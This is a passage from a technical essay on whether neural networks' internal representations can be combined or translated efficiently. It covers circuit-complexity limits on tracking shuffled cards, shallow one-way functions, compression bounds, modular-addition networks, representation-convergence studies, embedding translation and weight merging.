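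One model stores the moves as the dealer called them. Another stores the arrangement of the cards after each move and works out the moves by comparing consecutive arrangements. If the cards go from BADCE to ABDCE, the dealer must have swapped the first two. A random shuffle leaves the cards in a random arrangement, so this model also needs about 6.9 bits per step. Both models are as short as possible and very shallow.

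Translating arrangements into moves is an NC0 calculation, since each move depends on only two arrangements. The reverse is much harder to do in parallel, because the last arrangement depends on all the moves and their order. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) proves that computing the whole list of arrangements from the moves is NC1-complete, even when every move is an even permutation (an even number of swaps). This means a very shallow circuit can turn any problem in NC1 into one of this kind. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves the same for following five or more shuffled objects in a video. So unless TC0 = NC1, no single pass of fixed depth can translate moves into arrangements for lists of every length.

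A TC0 circuit can track the order of four or fewer cards as they are swapped. With two cards, this only requires determining whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. An AC0 circuit can't do even that, a result proved in the 1980s without relying on any conjecture. This proves that, for transformers with fixed precision, some translations are possible in only one direction.

The cards resemble the recipe and the taste from the previous section, with the arrangements as the recipe and the moves as the taste, but they involve no cryptography. The obstacle here is that the steps have to happen one after another. An ordinary program can still follow n shuffles in n steps, which fits within a reasonable time limit.

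### How much help does a shallow translator need?

If a single pass can't find the arrangements on its own, giving it a few extra bits won't be enough. Suppose a hint of c log n bits, for some constant c, always allowed a fixed shallow circuit to translate the moves. There are only about n^c such hints, so a larger circuit could try them all in parallel and check each result in fixed depth, by testing whether each arrangement follows from the one before. That circuit would need no hint, so TC0 would equal NC1. If the two classes differ, then for every constant c, some lists of moves need a hint longer than c log n bits. The chain rule then fails for shallow programs, because storing the arrangements first takes 6.9n bits in total and storing the moves first takes noticeably more.

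Few extra bits are needed, however, because we can store checkpoints. If a network can track 30 moves in one pass, we give it every thirtieth arrangement, and it works forward from the nearest earlier one. For 3,000 moves this takes about 100 checkpoints of 6.9 bits each, or 690 bits, compared with 20,700 bits for the moves themselves. In the recipe example, by contrast, the translator needed 236 bits of help for a 256-bit recipe.

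Alternatively, the model can write down the arrangement after every move, so each pass has to apply only one. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) notes that a transformer with only one or two layers can do this for any number of cards.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested this on small transformers using only the 60 even permutations, so a guess at the final arrangement is right about 1.7 percent of the time. Networks that wrote out every arrangement were always right, for lists of up to 128 moves. Replacing the written steps with filler or random tokens lowered accuracy to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent. Networks that wrote only every kth arrangement, for any k above one, also did no better than guessing. That failure probably comes from training rather than limited depth, since a four-layer transformer could track about 30 moves in one pass when trained with the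 correct arrangement at every step.

Trained networks make translation easier in one respect. If a network computes an internal variable from its input in a single pass, the layers that compute it are a shallow encoder for that variable. Translating from another model's latent to the variable is then fast if the other model can quickly generate an example, as in the previous section. For long lists, a single pass can't compute the arrangement of the cards from the input, so the arrangement can appear only in a model that takes more sequential steps or already has the arrangements stored.

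### Why shallow models can still fail to combine

The two models of the cards are easy to combine because translation in one direction is enough. A program that stores the arrangements can calculate the moves from them, so a single program with 6.9 bits per step contains both.

But we can also use the cards to construct two shallow models that don't combine. In the earlier XOR example, one model started with a, the other started with a XOR P(b), and both then supplied b. Now let a and b each be a list of n random arrangements, and let P turn a list of arrangements into a list of moves. The second model now starts with the list we get by applying each move in P(b) to the corresponding arrangement in a. A combined program can find P(b) by comparing the two starting lists, but it must then turn those moves back into the arrangements in b. Storing a checkpoint every 30 moves makes the program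 longer by about 3 percent of the length of b. The program doesn't need this extra length if it may take n steps in a row.

A one-way function causes a loss that extra depth doesn't remove. Even very shallow models probably can't always be combined into a program that runs in polynomial time, because very shallow circuits can probably compute one-way functions. In *Cryptography in NC0*, Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz (2006) show how to turn any one-way function in NC1 into one in which each output bit depends on at most four input bits. One-way functions in NC1 exist if, for example, most of the standard assumptions about hard problems in number theory are true.

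Shuffled cards also help to explain how such a construction is possible. The computer scientist David Barrington proved in the 1980s that we can write any yes-or-no calculation in NC1 as a list of shuffles of five objects. A single input bit determines each shuffle, and the combined effect of the whole list gives the answer. Suppose the list is g₁, g₂, g₃. We choose two random shuffles, h₁ and h₂, and publish these three instead:

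- g₁ followed by h₁
- the reverse of h₁, then g₂, then h₂
- the reverse of h₂, then g₃

The random shuffles cancel out, so the combined effect is unchanged. Apart from that effect, the published list is completely random and reveals nothing about the input. Yet each published shuffle depends on only one input bit and at most two random shuffles.

The new function takes the original input and the random shuffles, and outputs a disguised list for each output bit of the original function. Anyone who could invert the new function could also invert the original. Given an output of the original, they would make up random lists whose combined effects match it, invert the new function on those lists, and read off the input. Applebaum and colleagues use a related technique to make each output bit depend on only four input bits. *Minimizing Locality of One-Way Functions via Semi-Private Randomized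 Encodings* (Applebaum, Ishai and Kushilevitz, 2015) adds that two bits are never enough, and that there is evidence that three are.

The XOR example needs a one-way permutation, and a similar construction works for those, according to the journal version of *Cryptography in NC0*. If each bit of P(b) depends on four bits of b, each bit of a XOR P(b) depends on only five bits of the data. Both models and the programs that compute their intermediate strings from the data are then extremely shallow. But a combined program would still have to invert P, which can't be done in polynomial time.

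The loss may be a much smaller share of the data than the 50 percent in the original example. The random shuffles make up most of the new function's input, and a polynomial-time program can recover them once it has the original input. So the combined program needs at most as many extra bits as the original input contains.

If the combined program must be shallow, a weaker assumption than the usual cryptographic ones is enough. *Fine-grained Cryptography* constructs one-way functions in NC1 that no NC1 circuit can invert, assuming only that NC1 differs from a certain larger class of problems. A single pass through a transformer is no more powerful than an NC1 circuit, so these functions would remain hard for it to invert even if a polynomial-time algorithm could break every cipher.

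### Inputs of ordinary length

All these limits concern what happens as the input grows without bound. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may still solve hard problems easily when the input is short, and real inputs have a maximum length.

In a later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate how many layers are enough for any task that, like the shuffled cards, only requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states. The network combines the moves in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so each extra round doubles the number of moves it can handle. Their construction uses 4 layers per round plus 5 more, so 32 layers are enough for 64 moves and 80 layers are enough for 262,144. A large network could therefore translate moves into arrangements in one pass for any list we are likely to give it, if it had the right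 parameters.

They also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on the 60 even permutations and measured how many moves each network could follow with at least 95 percent accuracy. Following twice as many moves took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the construction. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven moves.

Networks trained by He and colleagues tracked about 8 moves with 2 layers, 30 with 4 layers and 110 with 8. Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line gives only about 31 moves for 8 layers. The two groups trained and measured their networks differently, so the number of moves a given depth allows in practice is uncertain by at least a factor of three.

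Networks not trained for the task do much worse than their depth allows. He and colleagues described the same problem in words to several Qwen3 language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, none of them found the final arrangement more than 3 percent of the time, even for four moves. With reasoning, the largest was right 62 percent of the time for four moves and 29 percent for eight. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The limit here is clearly what the models had learned, because even a small transformer can follow eight moves in one pass.

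Written reasoning also matters on ordinary mathematics problems. Replacing the reasoning of four open models with filler reduced their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13 and 33 percent. On problems like these, most of the model's ability depends on a long series of passes, and the relevant intermediate strings may be in the text it writes as well as in its layers.

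### Are trained networks close to the shortest programs?

Wentworth's combining result and the translation theorem for programs also require models close to the shortest possible length. We can use a language model to build a program that prints its training data. If the network assigns the data probability p, a standard coding method encodes the data in about log₂(1/p) bits, which anyone with the network can decode. The full description of the data is the network plus the encoded data.

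Ordinary training reduces only the length of the encoded data, for a network of fixed size. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) studies training objectives for transformers that also count the length of the network's description. It proves that there are objectives whose minimum gives optimal compression of any data set, up to an additive constant, as the limits on the network's resources are relaxed. An additive constant is a tighter bound than the logarithmic error that Wentworth's argument allows. But the theorem applies only at the minimum, which the paper finds may be difficult to reach in practice.

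*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) analyses an idealised, Bayesian form of training. The learner averages the predictions of all possible parameter settings, giving more weight to those that have predicted well, instead of settling on one. Suppose a fraction 2^(−k) of the initial weight belongs to settings that predict about as well as the best one. The average then gives the data at least 2^(−k) times the probability that those settings give it, so the learner needs at most k more bits than they do to encode the whole data set.

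In singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Bushnaq starts from, k grows with the logarithm of the number of observations, multiplied by a coefficient that can be as large as half the number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters and 250 billion tokens, k could be as large as 19 billion bits. This error could be far larger than any single concept in the model, even though it grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

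An earlier sketch, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, compares this kind of learning to Solomonoff induction over programs with limited length, running time and memory, and treats ordinary training as an approximation to it that takes less computation. It makes this comparison for recurrent networks, which repeat the same step as they read their input and so get more depth from longer inputs, whereas a single pass through a transformer has the same depth for any input length. A learner that considers only programs within its limits has no guarantee when no such program can imitate the source of its data.

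Real training adjusts one set of parameters a little at a time, and it isn't clear why this should find short programs. The January 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that deep learning is nonetheless something like a feasible search for programs. The essay reports that many researchers at leading AI companies hold similar views, but it presents the idea as a hypothesis rather than finished research.

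*The KoLMogorov Test* (2025) approaches compression more directly, by asking language models to write short programs that print a given sequence. The task was extremely difficult for models of the time, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on real audio, text and DNA. Models trained for the task did compress artificial sequences better than existing methods. These results are more than a year and a half old, and current models are much better at writing code. Even with newer models, though, the test measures how well a model can find short programs for new data, so it can't show how close the model itself is to the shortest program for its training data.

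Comparing two networks gives a rough idea of that distance. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment from *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* in which two models were each trained on 250 billion tokens. One had 24 different layers, and the other ran a block of 12 layers twice. The looped model scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3) but was worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was 7.90 instead of 7.40, or about 0.094 extra bits per token.

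If this difference held for all 250 billion tokens, the looped model's encoded data would be about 24 billion bits longer. Leaving out 12 layers would save that much only if they contained at least 1.5 billion parameters of 16 bits each. Whichever description is shorter overall, the two lengths could easily differ by billions of bits, while the logarithm of the data's length is only about 40.

A program can also store the training code instead of the parameters and decode the data as it trains, predicting each batch of text before learning from it. A better training method that saves a hundredth of a bit per token would shorten the description of 250 billion tokens by 2.5 billion bits. Since engineers still find improvements of this size, descriptions based on current networks are probably at least billions of bits longer than necessary.

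At a perplexity of 7.40, the encoded data take about 720 billion bits, so 24 billion bits is only about 3 percent of the total. For two such models, Wentworth's argument would still guarantee a combined program at most about 6 percent too long.

But that guarantee is no use for a concept of ordinary size. Suppose the second model contains a library of a million bits. We can always add the library to the first model without using it, which makes the first model a million bits longer. Wentworth's argument allows the combined program to be longer than the first model by as much as the second model's excess, which could be 24 billion bits. The argument therefore improves on storing the unused library only if that excess is less than a million bits. The translation theorem for programs has the same weakness, because a million-bit concept could be missing from the other model when the error is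 billions of bits.

Generating an example and then encoding it doesn't require either model to be short. We can test trained networks for the properties this method does require, even if we don't know the length of the shortest program.

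## What happens when trained networks are combined or translated?

Small arithmetic networks are a good place to start because researchers can work out nearly everything that happens inside them. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms that seemed quite different.

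### The clock and the pizza

Both algorithms begin by placing each number on a circle. The clock algorithm adds the two angles. On a twelve-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3 this midpoint is at 15°, and doubling the angle gives 30° again. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer has its own pair of opposite slices.

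Two numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. On a circle with frequency 17, for example, each number is 17/59 of a turn past the one before. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 percent of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4 percent.

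In a pizza network, the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how much this score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to its variation over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later described the two as versions of one method that resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a whole number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, only 10 leaves remainders of 3 and 10.

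We can't split 59 this way because it is prime. But each circle still narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together on that circle, and several circles together leave only one. The number of circles needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove a bound that, for 59, gives five random circles at least a 90 percent chance of scoring the right answer above every other by a tenth of the maximum score.

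Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, conclude that the clock as first described doesn't arise in practice. They examined hundreds of networks, as well as a clock and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the pizza's disc in both clock and pizza networks. A third design, which receives the two numbers' positions side by side, keeps the two angles separate. Its four coordinates trace a torus, and adding them in pairs gives the disc.

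However, not every network shows the pizza's dependence on the difference. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues' ratio was at least 0.976 for every network tested. The output scores of networks that differed only in their random starting parameters had a correlation of just 0.446.

### Is a common description a combination?

Wentworth's combined program has to generate the intermediate strings of both programs it combines. McCracken and colleagues' common description doesn't meet this requirement, because it fits both algorithms by leaving out the details in which they differ. A network that runs several circles in parallel comes closer, because it contains several versions of the calculation.

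The networks also violate the premise about length. A plain table of the answers to all 3,481 sums takes about 20,500 bits. One of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' simplest designs has about 200,000 parameters. At 16 bits each, that is more than 3 million bits, about 150 times the length of the table.

If we apply the theorem to short programs for the two algorithms instead of to the networks, the intermediate strings are tables of positions on circles. A program can generate these tables from a few dozen bits, so combining them is possible but trivial.

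For translation, suppose one observable is the pair of numbers and the other is their sum. The sum is then a natural latent, because we can compute it from either observable and nothing else connects them. By the theorem, any latent that explains the connection must determine the sum. The pizza algorithm's midpoint does, since doubling its angle gives the position that the clock algorithm uses. But the midpoint also depends on the difference between the numbers, which can't be recovered from the clock algorithm's position. The difference isn't part of the natural latent, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it can be translated.

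Even when no linear map can translate between two networks, an equally fast translator may exist. Doubling an angle, for example, takes almost no computation, but no linear map can do it. The map would have to send each line of midpoints to one point on the circle, and because these lines all cross at the centre, it would send the entire disc to a single point. Linear maps also fail between networks that use different circles. We can convert a circle with frequency 17 into one with frequency 21 by multiplying every angle by 29, but the coordinates of the two circles are uncorrelated, so no linear map can capture any of the relationship between them.

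### Do large networks converge?

Researchers cannot fully analyse a large network, so they compare how two networks represent the same inputs. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. For their main evidence, they took a set of captioned photographs and listed, for each photograph, the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many entries the two lists shared. The overlap was larger for more capable models.

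They also reported convergence on measures that compare all the similarities at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that size alone can raise these scores. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 dimensions that all vary equally, two unrelated representations have a CKA of about 0.5 out of 1, but their lists of ten nearest neighbours overlap by only 1 percent on average. Depth can also raise scores, because researchers often report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

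Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one network and measuring how similar the networks then appear. After this correction, CKA largely stops growing with model size. The networks still place the same inputs near each other, but the distances between those inputs don't match across networks.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) also dispute this conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They attribute the lost growth in CKA partly to how the correction treats the best match between layers. For one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction, so they consider it an open question whether representations converge as a whole.

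They also examine a report that neighbour overlap collapses as the set of inputs grows. The ten nearest of 100,000 photographs are much more alike than the ten nearest of 1,000, so the larger set tests finer distinctions. If the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion to the set, the overlap stays nearly stable.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement about relations from agreement about distances. One of its measures links all the inputs in a tree with the shortest total length for each network, then compares the trees of two networks. But Shi and colleagues find that about 88 percent of the links that two trees share join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the measure adds little to comparing nearest neighbours.

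Similarity between networks may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks with random parameters were more similar to one another than trained ones were. The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence wouldn't by itself show that the networks represent a single underlying reality.

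None of these comparisons meets the premises of the guarantees. A vision network and a language model have different training data and predict different things, and nobody knows how close either is to the shortest description of its data. But they resemble Alice's two encoders, one for the photograph and one for the caption. If both networks represent the same scenes as similar, they must both extract something that the photograph and the caption share. This is weak evidence of redundancy, one of the two conditions for a natural latent. It is not evidence of mediation, which would require the shared part to explain every connection between photographs and captions.

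### Translating text embeddings

Building a translator is a direct way to test translation. A text embedding is a list of numbers, often 768, that a network assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. Two networks usually assign completely different lists to the same text.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method for translating between such networks without any examples of the same text in both. It trains a translator on a million embeddings from each of two networks, computed from different texts. The translator is trained to produce embeddings that a separate network can't distinguish from genuine ones, to preserve the similarities between texts, and to recover the original embedding after translating it into the other space and back.

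To test a translator, Jha and colleagues translated an embedding and checked whether the right text was the closest match among 8,192 candidates, or among 800 for the tweets. These are the results for pairs of networks built on different base models:

| Test | How often the right text came first |
| --- | --- |
| Questions and answers like those in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
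| To or from CLIP, which also learned from images | 0–72% |

These results are remarkable for ordinary text, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and the translator had to be found without a dictionary. The results for medical records are much weaker. A translator that works for everyday concepts can fail on specialised ones that rarely appear in its training data.

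Training vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor, and some training runs fail. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) gets the same or better results on the first test in less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. It ranks the right text first 96 to 100 percent of the time.

Dar's method sorts the embeddings from each network into 20 clusters, then pairs the clusters so that the similarities between clusters in one network match those in the other. It repeats this 30 times to reduce errors, fits a linear map to the matches, and improves the map step by step. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 ways to pair 20 clusters, and no known method solves every matching problem of this type quickly, but for these networks a simple search finds a good pairing in seconds.

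The finished translator is a table of 768 × 768 numbers. Applying it takes about 590,000 multiplications, or less than a thousandth of a second. At 16 bits per number, the table takes up about 9.4 million bits. This is far more than a single embedding, but only about 9 bits per text if we translate a million texts.

However, finding the right text among 8,192 candidates takes only 13 bits of information, and the translations are far from exact. After Dar removes the average embedding, which all texts share, the cosine similarity between a translation and the true embedding is between 0.49 and 0.71. The square of the similarity is the share of the true embedding that the translation accounts for, so between half and three-quarters is missing. The missing part may be noise or concepts that the linear map can't translate.

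A poor translation can look good if the vectors' average is not subtracted before measuring similarity. For one pair of networks, Jha and colleagues' vec2vec reached a similarity of 0.87 and found the right text 95 percent of the time, while a simpler method almost never found the right text despite reaching a similarity of 0.85.

### What a linear map can show

If a linear map successfully translates features between two networks, then those features can be translated with little computation, which the probabilistic theorem doesn't guarantee. The map's success also suggests that recovering these features from the other network isn't as hard as recovering a one-way function's input from its output.

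Experiments on trained networks can't show that an efficient translator always exists. If one network represented s and another represented only f(s), where f is hard to invert, no linear map would recover s, but a test based on finding similar texts might not detect the loss. Experiments also tend to report the features that translated well, and those are the least likely to involve hard computation.

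Stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through an adapter, to test whether the second network can use the first one's internal variables. According to Dar's summary of earlier work, Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015 and Bansal and colleagues in 2021 found that a linear adapter is often enough. Both studies used image networks.

Dar and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models sometimes don't need a trained adapter. They described each internal vector by its similarity to the vectors for a set of words, much as we might describe a place by its distances from landmarks. If these similarities match across two models, the description means the same in both.

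Stitching can also require little computation. For two language models that use vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear adapter takes about 17 million multiplications per token, compared with about seven billion for a model with seven billion parameters.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls stitching a rigorous test of whether two internal spaces are interchangeable, but its rigor depends on the task. If the task is to sort photographs into ten equally common classes, the adapter needs to pass on only about 3.3 bits per photograph. Almudévar and Ortega's theorem has the same limitation. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text is a more demanding test, but a stitched model could still do well even if the adapter didn't pass on every concept in the original.

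### Averaging the weights of two networks

Engineers sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This takes one addition and one division per weight, and the merged network is no larger than either original. Wentworth and Lorell see the success of merging as one sign that networks converge on common representations.

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when they compute exactly the same function. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two neurons. The first neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for −x. Swapping the neurons gives a second network that computes the same function. If we average the weights of these two networks, each neuron receives half of x plus half of −x, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

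A layer of 1,024 neurons can be ordered in about 10^2640 ways, and two networks that start from different random weights are unlikely to end up with the same order. Averaging weights therefore works best for networks that were trained from the same starting network. In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues trained copies of an image network further with different settings, then averaged the copies' weights. The merged network was often more accurate than the best individual copy.

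Jha and colleagues' experiments also show how much a shared base model matters. Three of their networks build on the same language model, BERT. Among these three, the right text ranked first at least 99 percent of the time even without translating the embeddings. For networks built on different base models, untranslated embeddings almost never matched.

Matching neurons before averaging can help when the networks have no common ancestor. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can merge some independently trained image networks. For a single layer of 1,024 neurons, a standard algorithm finds the best matching in about a billion steps, without trying every possible order.

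Merging still differs from combining programs in Wentworth's sense, because we generally can't recover either original network from the average. The premises differ too, because engineers often merge networks trained on different data to get the abilities of both. When networks share data and a common ancestor, they have so much in common that a combined program would gain very little over either one.

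Averaging the predictions of two networks comes closer to what the theorem describes. Suppose each network has a billion 16-bit parameters and encodes its training data in 720 billion bits. We store both networks and assign the data the average of their probabilities. This average is at least half the higher probability, so the encoded data grow by at most one bit. The second network adds 16 billion bits, or about 2 percent of the total.

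Running the two networks side by side gives a program that contains every internal variable of both and takes about twice as long to run as either one alone. This program is also shorter than Wentworth's argument could guarantee if each network were 3 percent longer than necessary. But neither network uses any of the other's concepts.

### Similar predictions, different representations

For one common type of network, equal predictions are enough to guarantee a fast translation. Language models and most image classifiers end by giving the input x a vector f(x) and each possible output y a vector g(y). The score for y is the product f(x)·g(y), and the network converts the scores into probabilities. For any two outputs, y and y₀, this means that

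log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If two networks assign the same probabilities, the left side is the same for both. When the vectors have M numbers, M suitable choices of y give M linear equations. Solving them expresses one network's f(x) as a fixed matrix times the other's. The only other condition is that the vectors vary in all M dimensions. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) builds on this known result.

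For M = 4,096, solving the equations once takes roughly 7 × 10^10 steps, or about a minute at a billion steps a second. After that, each translation takes about 17 million multiplications. This guarantee doesn't require natural latents or near-shortest length, and a one-way function can't make the translation hard to compute, because the step from f(x) to the scores is linear. But the guarantee covers only the last layer, so an earlier layer of one network could still contain a recipe s while both last layers contain only f(s).

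The guarantee also fails when the predictions are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of networks whose predictions become as similar as we like while their vectors f(x) stay unrelated. The second network has the same output vectors as the first but assigns them to different outputs. As the output vectors get longer, both networks become more certain of the same answer.

In one calculation, making the output vectors six times as long reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of predictions differ, from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the correlation between the two representations never rose above 0.001, where 1 means that a linear map translates perfectly between them.

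The difference can remain hidden because most outputs are very unlikely. Two networks may both assign almost all the probability to "cat" for a photograph, while one rates "chair" as more likely than "spaceship" and the other does the reverse. This hardly affects the divergence but can completely change how their concepts are arranged.

If the observables are the photograph and its label, the label is nearly a natural latent, and we can read it from either network's f(x). The rest of f(x) fails to translate, which is consistent with the translation theorem because the theorem doesn't cover it.

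Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, while in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The correlation between the two networks' representations was 0.55. The networks were about equally accurate, but the divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so this pair is far from meeting the premise of equal predictions. The networks also had to represent every photograph with just two numbers, which makes it hard to place each of the ten classes next to all the classes it resembles.

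On artificial data, wider networks made more similar predictions and had more similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues also propose a stricter measure of the difference between predictions that accounts for unlikely outputs. If this difference is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2Mε. The guarantee is useful only if ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.0001 when M = 4,096. For the two photograph networks, M was 2 and the difference was about 1.55, far above the limit of 0.25.

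### The same picture from tangled parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that draw the same pictures. Each network receives the position of a pixel and returns its colour. One of the pictures is a symmetrical skull. A network that people evolved step by step, by selecting images they liked, represents the symmetry internally. Networks trained in the usual way to draw the same skull typically have two separate but entangled mechanisms for the two sides.

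These networks almost perfectly meet the premises that the data are the same and the predictions equal, but the tangled network fails the premise about length because it describes the same shape twice. If one side of the skull takes 5,000 bits to describe and the other is its mirror image, a program that describes both sides separately is about 5,000 bits too long. The translation theorem for programs allows an error proportional to that excess, so it does not guarantee that the tangled network's internal description determines the shape.

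We can still find the shape by generating the picture and encoding one side of it, no matter how tangled the network is inside. But this doesn't locate a variable inside the network that controls the shape. To make both eye sockets larger, we might have to change two mechanisms, and changing either might disturb something else. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the more general problem that two representations can be equivalent for everything we observe and still differ when we intervene on them.

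### Has anyone looked for natural latents?

No published experiment seems to test directly whether a trained network's internal variables are natural latents. The experiments on neighbours, embeddings and stitching measure how similar or interchangeable two networks are, but none measures both mediation and redundancy.

A direct test looks feasible. We could cut photographs of bicycles in half, use one network to read the colour from each half, and count how often the two readings disagree. The disagreement rate is the redundancy error, d. To check a second network's latent for mediation, we could have that network generate a new left half from its latent, then join this to the real right half and train a classifier to distinguish the composites from real photographs.

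If the classifier does no better than guessing, the latent appears to explain everything that connects the two halves. If its advantage is ε, and no other fast test has a larger one, the translated colour differs from the colour in the right half at most d + ε of the time. With 2 percent disagreement and an advantage of 3 percentage points, at most 5 percent of translations would be wrong. However, a trained classifier's advantage is only a lower bound on ε, because a better classifier might detect a connection that the first one missed.
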